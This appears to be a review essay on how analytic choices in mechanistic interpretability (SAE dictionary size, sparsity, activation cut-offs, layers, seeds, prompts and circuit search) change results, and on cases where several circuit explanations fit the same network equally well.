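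Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 small by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a first. The second SAE approximated each direction as a combination of about four of 2,304 more basic features. A feature for Albert Einstein became a mixture that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the basic features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the decompositions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

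Features in early layers seem to depend less on dictionary size than features in later layers. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained a six-layer model on drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, then trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 16 times as many features as the model's residual stream has dimensions. In layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0), more than 80% of the features in the 8× dictionary had a match in the 16× dictionary with a similarity above 0.9. In layers 3 to 5, only 55% to 65% did. The average similarity of the best match fell just from 0.94 to about 0.90, so a researcher who reported only the average would have missed most of the change.

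These results are consistent with those from GPT-2 small because they concern different questions. Varadi and colleagues checked whether the smaller dictionary's features reappear in the larger one. The 657 unmatched features are in the larger dictionary but not the smaller one, and doubling a dictionary's size must produce some such features unless features split.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there is a true, fixed list of atomic features, that a network builds each representation from a few of them, and that larger SAEs recover more of the list, starting with the most common features. By analogy, someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save space with the single word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own she would need another word for "without the sidewalk", so "tree" and "sidewalk" serve her better. The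 theory predicts that features in small dictionaries persist in larger ones, and that a broad feature lost through splitting returns once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its parts.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, using dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 features had matches at all five larger sizes. In three hierarchies of concepts (word prefixes, places and species), SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes, and some broad features faded and then returned as the dictionary grew. A researcher who compared only two sizes could have found such a feature missing at the larger one and concluded that it had split permanently.

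This is good evidence that dictionary size changes features less arbitrarily than the splitting examples suggest. However, the 70% figure covers fewer than 3,000 features, so it does not show that most of the 131,072 features in the largest dictionary are atomic. The theory also requires a suitable sparsity setting. In addition, Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, whereas Leask and colleagues studied models that generate text.

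All these figures depend on what counts as a match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together. In its model of splitting, a feature divides into parts that share its direction but are active on different inputs. If it splits into four equal parts, each part has a direction similarity of 1 with the original, but an activity similarity of only √(1/4), or 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, the feature would count as having survived by direction but disappeared by activity. The measures usually agree better than this. For features with a direction similarity above 0.5, Leask and colleagues found that one measure predicted 87% of the variation in the other.

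### Sparsity

The L0 of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the number of features active on each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers have usually treated the choice as a matter of preference, with a lower L0 making the activations easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate.

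One experiment used artificial data made from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average, to train SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. At 11, the SAE recovered the true features exactly. At 18, some of its features were mixtures, but many were still correct. At 5, every feature was affected.

An invented example shows why setting L0 too low produces features that mix concepts. Suppose concept A is always present and concept B is present half the time, each adding one unit in its own direction, and the SAE may use only one feature. A feature for A alone has a squared error of 0 when B is absent and 1 when B is present, which averages 0.5. A feature that points towards A plus half of B has an error of 0.2 in both cases. Training therefore favours the mixture, although no such concept exists in the data.

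The same thing happened in the artificial data. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE containing the true features. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and here that comparison would have led them to discard the correct SAE. The mixtures can also include negative amounts of concepts that rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of Harry Potter.

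The correct L0 for a real model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to estimate it by measuring the similarity between an SAE's feature directions, because directions that mix several underlying features tend to have some of them in common. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few SAE features also worked best at about 200, which independently supports the estimate. Many public SAEs, even for large models, have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding an exact optimum, because for some SAEs it hardly changes over a wide range of L0.

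### Features that miss their own examples

Sparsity can also keep a feature inactive on inputs that its label covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a simple property, the first letter of a word, so that they could check every case. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6,510 appeared to detect words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could correctly name that word's first letter.

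Another feature, number 1,085, was active on "short" and supplied the first-letter information instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active on that word, so its contribution was about as large. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

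An SAE feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because the "short" feature already encodes the first letter. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can represent the word and its first letter with one feature instead of two, which is sparser and loses nothing in reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and lower L0. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main first-letter feature is completely inactive and a single other feature has replaced it.

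Labels are unlikely to reveal the problem, since "short" would not be among the examples shown to the labelling model. This matters most when someone wants to use a feature as an alarm. A feature labelled "deception" might be active on deceptive text every time a researcher checks it and still miss whole categories of deception that more specific features have absorbed.

At low L0, the first-letter features were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At high L0, they were active on more of both. On average, they matched their letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of about 200 is much higher, but it came partly from more than 100 different probing tasks, and their probes could combine several features. A researcher who tunes L0 on one task may therefore choose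 a poor value for another.

### The cut-off for "active"

After training, a researcher still has to decide how high a feature's value must be before it counts as active. Suppose a feature has a value of 9 on "dog", 4 on "wolf" and 1 on "cat". With a cut-off of 5 it looks like a feature for dogs, with a cut-off of 3 it covers dogs and their relatives, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it might be a feature for animals. The choice of cut-off doesn't change the feature's influence on the network.

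A single cut-off does not suit every feature. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) recorded each feature's highest value over 17.5 million tokens and found that these maximums varied widely, so one feature might never reach a cut-off that another almost always exceeds. The study therefore divided each value by the feature's own maximum and set the cut-off as a fraction of that maximum. This makes features comparable, but a single extreme value can raise a feature's maximum and make it look less active everywhere else.

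The type of SAE partly determines when a feature counts as active. In a TopK SAE, the same value can count on one token and not on another. After training, a BatchTopK SAE uses one cut-off for all features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some features in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 were active too often and others too rarely. They suspect that JumpReLU SAEs did better at high L0 because each feature has its own learned cut-off.

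### Layer and token position

The most obvious choice in probing is which layer to probe. Varadi and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer of their molecular model to predict how many more bonds an atom could form, from 0 to 4. Accuracy was very high from layer 1 onwards and peaked at 99.08% in layer 3. To check whether the model uses this information, they steered it by adding the probe's direction to its activations, and measured the effect on the next bond. This effect also peaked at layer 3. Steering there moved probability from single bonds to double and triple ones, although it rarely changed which bond the model ranked first.

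The layer also affects whether features generalise. The same molecule can be written as several different strings, depending on which atom comes first. Varadi and colleagues compared the features active on different spellings of the same molecule. The two sets were almost identical in layer 0 (Jaccard index about 0.97), but they overlapped less in deeper layers and with larger dictionaries. A feature from a late layer may therefore appear to represent a chemical group when it partly reflects the order in which the model read the atoms.

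The right token to test can change from layer to layer. In Gemma-2-2B, information about a word's first letter starts at the word itself, and by layer 17 attention has moved it to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. After that, ablating features at the word has little effect. A researcher who ablated features only at the word in layer 20 might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 for this reason.

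Choosing the layer with the best probe accuracy inflates the reported score if the same test data is used for both the choice and the score. Suppose a model has 12 layers and a probe at any of them would be right 80% of the time in the long run. On 200 test prompts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent across layers, the best of the 12 would score about 84.6% on average. In practice, probes at different layers make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If their scores correlate at 0.75, it falls from 4.6 points to about 2.3.

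She can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting its accuracy on another. The same precaution applies to dictionary size and L0. Leask and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits their task, but the score used to choose the size will also be too high.

### Texts and prompts

What an SAE learns depends partly on the text it is trained on. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two SAEs shared only 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, produced much less overlap, mostly zero and never above 15%.

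The text used to evaluate features matters at least as much. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how well a feature's label predicts where the feature is active, using two models and about 250 features per experiment. In one test, called simulation, a language model uses only the label to predict the feature's value on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

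When the steps of the labelling procedure were varied, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Across all four tests and both models, the type of SAE never accounted for more than 11%. If a paper reports a better score for a new type of SAE using one text and one draw, the improvement may therefore be due to which examples were drawn.

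The averages hide this problem. Across four collections of text, the average simulation score in Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.57 to 0.71, but the ranking of individual features changed. In three of the four tests, the ten highest-scoring features on two random draws from the same text overlapped about as little as two random sets of ten from 250 features, which share less than one feature on average. Rewording a label mattered much less, except in one test that van der Ben and colleagues consider unreliable in general.

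Some of the variation between texts may be real, since a feature for computer code should score differently on GitHub and on Wikipedia. But such specialisation does not easily explain why the top ten features for simulation overlapped less than expected by chance between the Pile and C4, which are both large collections of general text.

Researchers often choose a few high-scoring features to study or steer with, so an unstable ranking can change what they find, as it did with Moghadasi and Ghaderi's "keys" feature in the IOI task.

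Lan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that steering can also work less well on prompts unlike those used to develop it, and they recommend testing it on varied benchmarks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest one reason why steering with SAE features often works poorly. If a feature mixes correlated concepts, adding it pushes the network towards all of them at once, including combinations that never occur in real text. They did not test this explanation.

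### Stable features and shared subspaces

The random seed is another choice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the features that change from run to run matter less than this result suggests.

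Researchers trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting values, and counted how often each feature reappeared. A feature reappeared in another run if that run had a feature with a direction similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

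They then removed features and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the activations and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next word. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable features still did far more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. Many unstable features seem to detect fragments of spelling, such as words that start with "Tro".

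This supports the claim that stable features carry most of the useful signal on average. But an average over ordinary text gives little weight to anything rare, so a researcher looking for a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million cannot assume that the relevant feature is stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs, taken together, spanned nearly the same subspace, a region of the space of possible activations. Different sets of features can span the same subspace, just as two people can describe every point in a field using different directions, one by its distance north and east of a corner and the other by its distance north-east and north-west. To check that having several possible descriptions could cause the instability, they built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in a single plane. Different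 runs reliably recovered the 80, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In the artificial data, a shared plane was enough to produce unstable features. In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively spanned a much larger subspace, 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A subspace that large would also contain a good part of many other sets of directions, so the overlap is less striking than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

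As a remedy, they pooled features from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained fewer unstable features. The method requires several training runs, but researchers don't have to decide which run was right.

Measuring stability also reveals a problem that label scores don't. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, a control they named after the dead salmon of brain imaging. Many of the features still got high-scoring labels, but few reappeared across runs.

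The share of unstable features varied with the model, the layer and the dictionary size.

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% |
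| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

With the smaller dictionary, features in GPT-2 and Gemma became more stable in deeper layers. This pattern did not hold in Pythia, where quadrupling the dictionary made features much more stable in layer 4 but much less stable in layer 7. A researcher who tested only one of these layers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of dictionary size in the other.

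A feature can also be stable across training runs and still be wrong. In GPT-2, lowering the number of active features per token from 80 to 32 reduced the share of unstable features from 11.8% to 5.3%. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in other models that having too few active features makes an SAE mix concepts together. If the same is true of GPT-2, the runs may agree more with fewer active features partly because training pushes them all towards the same mixtures.

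## Whether different explanations of the same network can all be right

If two analysts find different circuits for the same behaviour, one of them may have made a mistake, or the network may contain several circuits that pass every test the analysts used. The second case is called non-identifiability, which means that different explanations satisfy the same evidence and criteria equally well. For example, if an instrument measures only the sum of two numbers and reads 10, the numbers could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. Repeating the measurement gives a more precise sum but does not reveal the two numbers.

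### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

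There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first check is true. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check is true. An explanation of the network has to specify which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

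Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's output perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

One neuron can have several readings, depending on the cut-off above which the analyst counts it as "on". Suppose its value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.5 when only the first is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.2, the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1. With a cut-off of 0.45 it copies the first input, and with a cut-off of 0.7 it computes whether both inputs are 1.

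They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out. To test a match, they changed the neurons' values and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median number of interpreted circuits was 38, and with five it was 910,000. No network had only one. The number fell when the researchers trained a network of the same size to compute up to four functions at once, so spare capacity is probably one reason there are so many explanations.

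These totals probably overstate the number of truly different mechanisms, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one connection that hardly matters. But that objection does not apply to the finding that two different algorithms matched the same network perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

### Two circuits for one language task

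Language models have too many possible circuits to list, but a researcher who has found one circuit can search for a second. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the IOI task in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using a search that penalises connections from the earlier circuit. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections (a Jaccard index of 0.04), while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

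Standard searches would not find the second circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these searches average each connection's score over all the prompts and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles every prompt the same way.

Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid ways to do the task, but their figures suggest that the two circuits are not simply backups for each other. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though the rest of the network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. The 96 connections that the circuits share may be essential, or the remaining connections outside the second circuit may interfere with it. The search also adjusts which connections to keep until the circuit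 succeeds, so it could assemble a route that the full network does not normally use.

### Circuits that look different and work alike

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a more reassuring explanation, that many differences between circuits do not affect what the circuits do. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task. The model sees five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more unrelated words and then the first five again, and it should produce the sixth. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. They ran the search three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

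In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words tended to be bigger. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.01 to 0.03 on the Jaccard index. From these first results, a researcher could have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

But most circuits also worked on the other bands. In the four larger models, circuits from the two rarer bands gave the right word on 92% to 97% of prompts with more common words. Circuits from the two more common bands gave the right word on only 72% to 92% of prompts with rarer words, which the researchers attribute to these circuits' smaller size. Even connections that appeared in only one band's circuit raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

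The circuits also shared a core of connections. The connections present in all five conditions achieved only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy on their own. Adding those present in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

The search method, ACDC, helps to explain why the circuits differ. It goes through the connections one at a time and drops any whose removal barely changes the output. If two connections carry the same information, dropping the first changes little because the second still works. Dropping the second would then damage the output, so the search keeps it. Small differences between prompts can decide which connection the search keeps, although the model uses both.

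### Whether the test could have found a difference

To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. The first symbol of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table memorised in training. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged copying and left the memorised answers intact, while ablating MLPs did the reverse, so the two rules relied on different parts of the network.

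In these six networks, the same search and transfer tests did find a difference. Connections specific to one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. This positive control shows that the tests work when a network has two clearly separate mechanisms, but mechanisms in a language model may be harder to separate.

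The transfer test can also miss small effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage for a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Connections specific to a band did help their own band more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. The researchers attribute this advantage to resampled activations, because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros.

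That evidence is weak for the three largest models, because replacing activations with zeros left the circuits with almost no accuracy and so little room for any advantage. When the researchers used average activations instead, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, which was larger than in the original test but not statistically significant. A modest amount of specialisation therefore remains possible. The study also did not test whether the models treat rare and common words differently at particular token positions or in the features inside a component.

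Many earlier studies could not have seen the pattern because they scored whole components instead of single connections. Scoring whole components leaves connections outside the circuit in place, as happened with the published IOI circuit. In the largest model, the connections shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% when scored as single connections and about 97% when scored as whole components. The higher score makes the shared connections look like an almost complete circuit, so a researcher would not notice that connections are missing or that different circuits fill the gap with different ones.

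### Whether circuits succeed on the same prompts

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, the grid of 15,840 analyses of IOI, seems to contradict this result. It compares circuits by whether they get the same prompts right, using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, if two circuits are each right on a random 90% of prompts, they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 3/18, or 0.17.

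Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but chance alone would give about 59.7%, so their kappa was 0.015. Mahale therefore rejects the idea that the analyses found different versions of one mechanism.

However, Bayat Makou and colleagues also found low kappa values. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but kappa was between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands and near zero for circuits from the same band. They took this to mean that a circuit's errors vary from one search to the next in a way unrelated to word frequency. Both studies found circuits that make different mistakes, but they disagree about what that implies. A transfer test compares average accuracy, which can be the same for two circuits that fail on different prompts.

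Kappa is also informative only if both circuits are tested on the same prompts. In Mahale's grid, the random seed selects the prompts, and *Explanation Multiplicity* does not state whether Mahale then scored all the circuits on a common set. If not, kappa would be close to zero whatever the circuits had in common. The same problem may explain the near-zero values for circuits from the same band in the copying study, since each of those circuits came from a separate draw with its own test prompts.

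The two studies differ in several other ways that could account for their conclusions.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a word | IOI |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Search | Drops connections one at a time and rechecks the output | Scores all connections at once, using gradients |
| What varied | Word frequency and the draw of prompts | Seven choices, including ablation method, metric and threshold |
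| Circuit size | About 390 to 4,000 connections, similar within each model | 10 to 10,000 connections |
| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the full model's, above 70 million parameters | About 51% for the smallest circuits, 95% for the largest |

The difference in search method may matter a lot. Gradient scores rate each connection separately, so the highest-scoring ones may not join up into a working circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a gradient method, EAP-IG, on their own task. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits with as many connections as the ACDC circuits reached only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy. Some of Mahale's smaller circuits may have done little better than chance for the same reason.

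The two results are therefore compatible, since circuits can be interchangeable when one careful method finds them on slightly different inputs but not when the method, metric and size all change. One could test this by taking only the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid, matching them for size and scoring them on the same new prompts.

### Explanations of random networks

A full analysis with interpretability methods can also return an explanation when the system lacks the relevant mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls any such case a "dead salmon", after the brain-imaging study of a dead fish. A neural network with random weights is a convenient example, because it has the same architecture as a trained network but has learned nothing.

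Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models of many sizes, with both trained weights and weights randomised in several ways (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, SAEs for random and trained networks got similar scores for how well labels described their features and how accurately they reconstructed the activations. A high label score alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

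*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that works for any method with a numerical score. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B randomised versions of it, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. So 20 are just enough for a significant result at the 5% level, and only if the trained network scores better than all of them.

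The paper applies the test to probes for sentiment in BERT, an early language model. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Random layers scramble the representation of each word without erasing it, so a probe can still learn which patterns go with words such as "terrible". In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

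The result depends on the comparison a researcher chooses. In a third experiment, on the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers kept Pythia-160M's trained word representations and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison isolates what the trained layers add to the word representations, whereas shuffling the labels would test only whether the probe had found any real pattern.

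The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. The test rules out explanations that the method would also have produced for a random network, but several incompatible explanations could pass it.

### Why more analysts cannot break a tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates estimation error, such as variation between samples of prompts, from non-identifiability. More data and better statistics reduce estimation error but do not remove non-identifiability. The paper illustrates this with a network whose single input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1, so the network has two routes that are each enough on their own. The table shows which circuits predict the network's output correctly in three tests.

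| Circuit | Leave the network alone | Force A to 1 | Force B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Correct | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 |
| B only | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 | Correct |
| A and B | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Suppose twenty teams look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the normal output. Each team has to choose between A and B, with no evidence favouring either. If twelve teams report A and eight report B, the split reflects the teams' habits or software and is no reason to prefer A.

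*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) puts the general point mathematically. Let o stand for everything researchers observe and z for the hidden mechanism. Each candidate explanation combines the observations with its own account, q, of how the mechanism relates to them:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Summing the right-hand side over every possible z gives p(o), whatever q is. Two explanations that contradict each other about the mechanism therefore fit the observations equally well, even if researchers know p(o) exactly. Collecting more observations of the same kind cannot determine which is right, no matter how many teams do it.

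Intervening on the network can distinguish the candidate circuits. In the example, forcing A to 1 rules out the circuit with only B, and forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves only the circuit that contains both. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. They can also add an assumption that rules some candidates out, but a preference for small circuits doesn't help in the example because A and B are the same size.

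When two explanations, A and B, fit the evidence equally well, giving the same network to many teams can reveal the tie. If some of twenty teams report A and others report B, their results would show that the evidence allows either, which a single team that found A would have no reason to suspect. This works only if the teams' methods differ in which explanation they produce, since twenty teams with the same software and settings might all report A.

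How the organisers combine the answers also matters. In NARPS, pooling the maps helped because the teams were estimating the same quantities. If the organisers of a circuit study kept only what every team had found, they would discard both A and B. A milder version of this happened in the copying study, where the connections common to all five conditions performed poorly but those common to most performed well.

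*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit equally well. In the example, teams that report A or B are right that their component is sufficient, but wrong if they call it *the* mechanism. Méloux and colleagues note that a single explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control behaviour. Either A or B is enough for prediction under normal conditions. Control is harder, because if someone ablates A to stop the network from outputting 1, the network still outputs 1 through B.

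## Whether interpretability needs multi-team replications

Independent groups have already published conflicting explanations of the same kind of network, although nobody had organised a study to compare them. The clearest case concerns small networks that learned to combine permutations, where the conflict took three papers and about 20 months to resolve.

### Three explanations of one small network

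A permutation is a rearrangement of a list, such as a shuffle of five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so there are only 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and a researcher can test the network on all of them. The network has one hidden layer, and mathematicians understand the task completely.

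*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that such networks multiply matrices. Every shuffle corresponds to a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the input weights look up the two matrices, the neurons multiply them, and the output weights compare the product with every possible answer. The idea extended an earlier explanation of networks that do modular addition, so the researchers looked for matrix entries inside the network.

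The researchers found two kinds of matrix that accounted for nearly all of the input weights. The scores predicted by the proposed algorithm explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product of the larger matrices, the network's error (its loss) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing.

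In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They started by plotting the raw input to each neuron, which took only a few distinct values. Shuffles that produced the same value belonged to the same mathematical family, such as all the shuffles that put a particular card in a particular position.

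In their explanation, each neuron checks one such fact, for example whether a certain card ends up in position 1. The first shuffle moves the card to an intermediate position and adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron, depending on that position. The second shuffle adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which intermediate position it moves to position 1. The two numbers cancel exactly when the positions match, so a total of zero means that the card ends up in position 1. The checks for all 25 combinations of card and position together identify any shuffle.

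This account predicts that the network should improve if its neurons output the absolute value of their total. They normally output zero for any negative total, so a single neuron cannot tell a negative total from a match. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

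The outputs alone could not show which account was right, because both rank the possible answers in the same way. Suppose the right answer orders the cards 2 3 1 5 4 and a wrong candidate orders them 2 3 1 4 5, so the two agree in three positions. For the larger matrices, the matrix account scores a candidate by the number of positions that agree minus one, which gives the wrong candidate 2 and the right one 4. The other account counts shared facts about positions, which gives them 3 and 5.

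*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then showed that both groups had described real properties of the neurons, but neither had a complete mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply. Stander and colleagues' account allowed many possible values for the weights and omitted the constant that the network adds to each output.

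In the new explanation, a neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. An input weight has this structure exactly when both earlier descriptions are true of it. The explanation also covers why networks in the first paper preferred one of two kinds of matrix of equal size. The preferred kind has a set of five vectors and needs at least 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair, while the other has a set of ten and needs at least 100.

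Wu and colleagues tested explanations of a network by turning them into proofs of the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and computes the margin by which the right answer beats the others. It then calculates how far the real network could differ from the ideal one. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than that difference. With a good explanation, the program should be able to prove high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input.

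| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The new explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The explanation by Stander and colleagues | 0% | not reported |

The 50.4% is an average, as the new explanation guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. On inspection, many of the networks with no guarantee did deviate from the proposed structure, so the proof had exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding. A 0% guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is for it, because the proof may rely on overly cautious estimates.

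### What the dispute shows about replication

Lan and colleagues open their call for auditing with this case and attribute the confusion to inconsistent methods. That is only partly right, since Stander and colleagues recreated the original setup precisely. The groups differed in what they examined and how complete an explanation they required before stopping.

Repeating either analysis would not have exposed the problem, because all 100 of the later networks had both the matrix structure that Chughtai and colleagues reported and the families of shuffles that Stander and colleagues reported. Interventions were not decisive either, since Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true and got results in the same direction.

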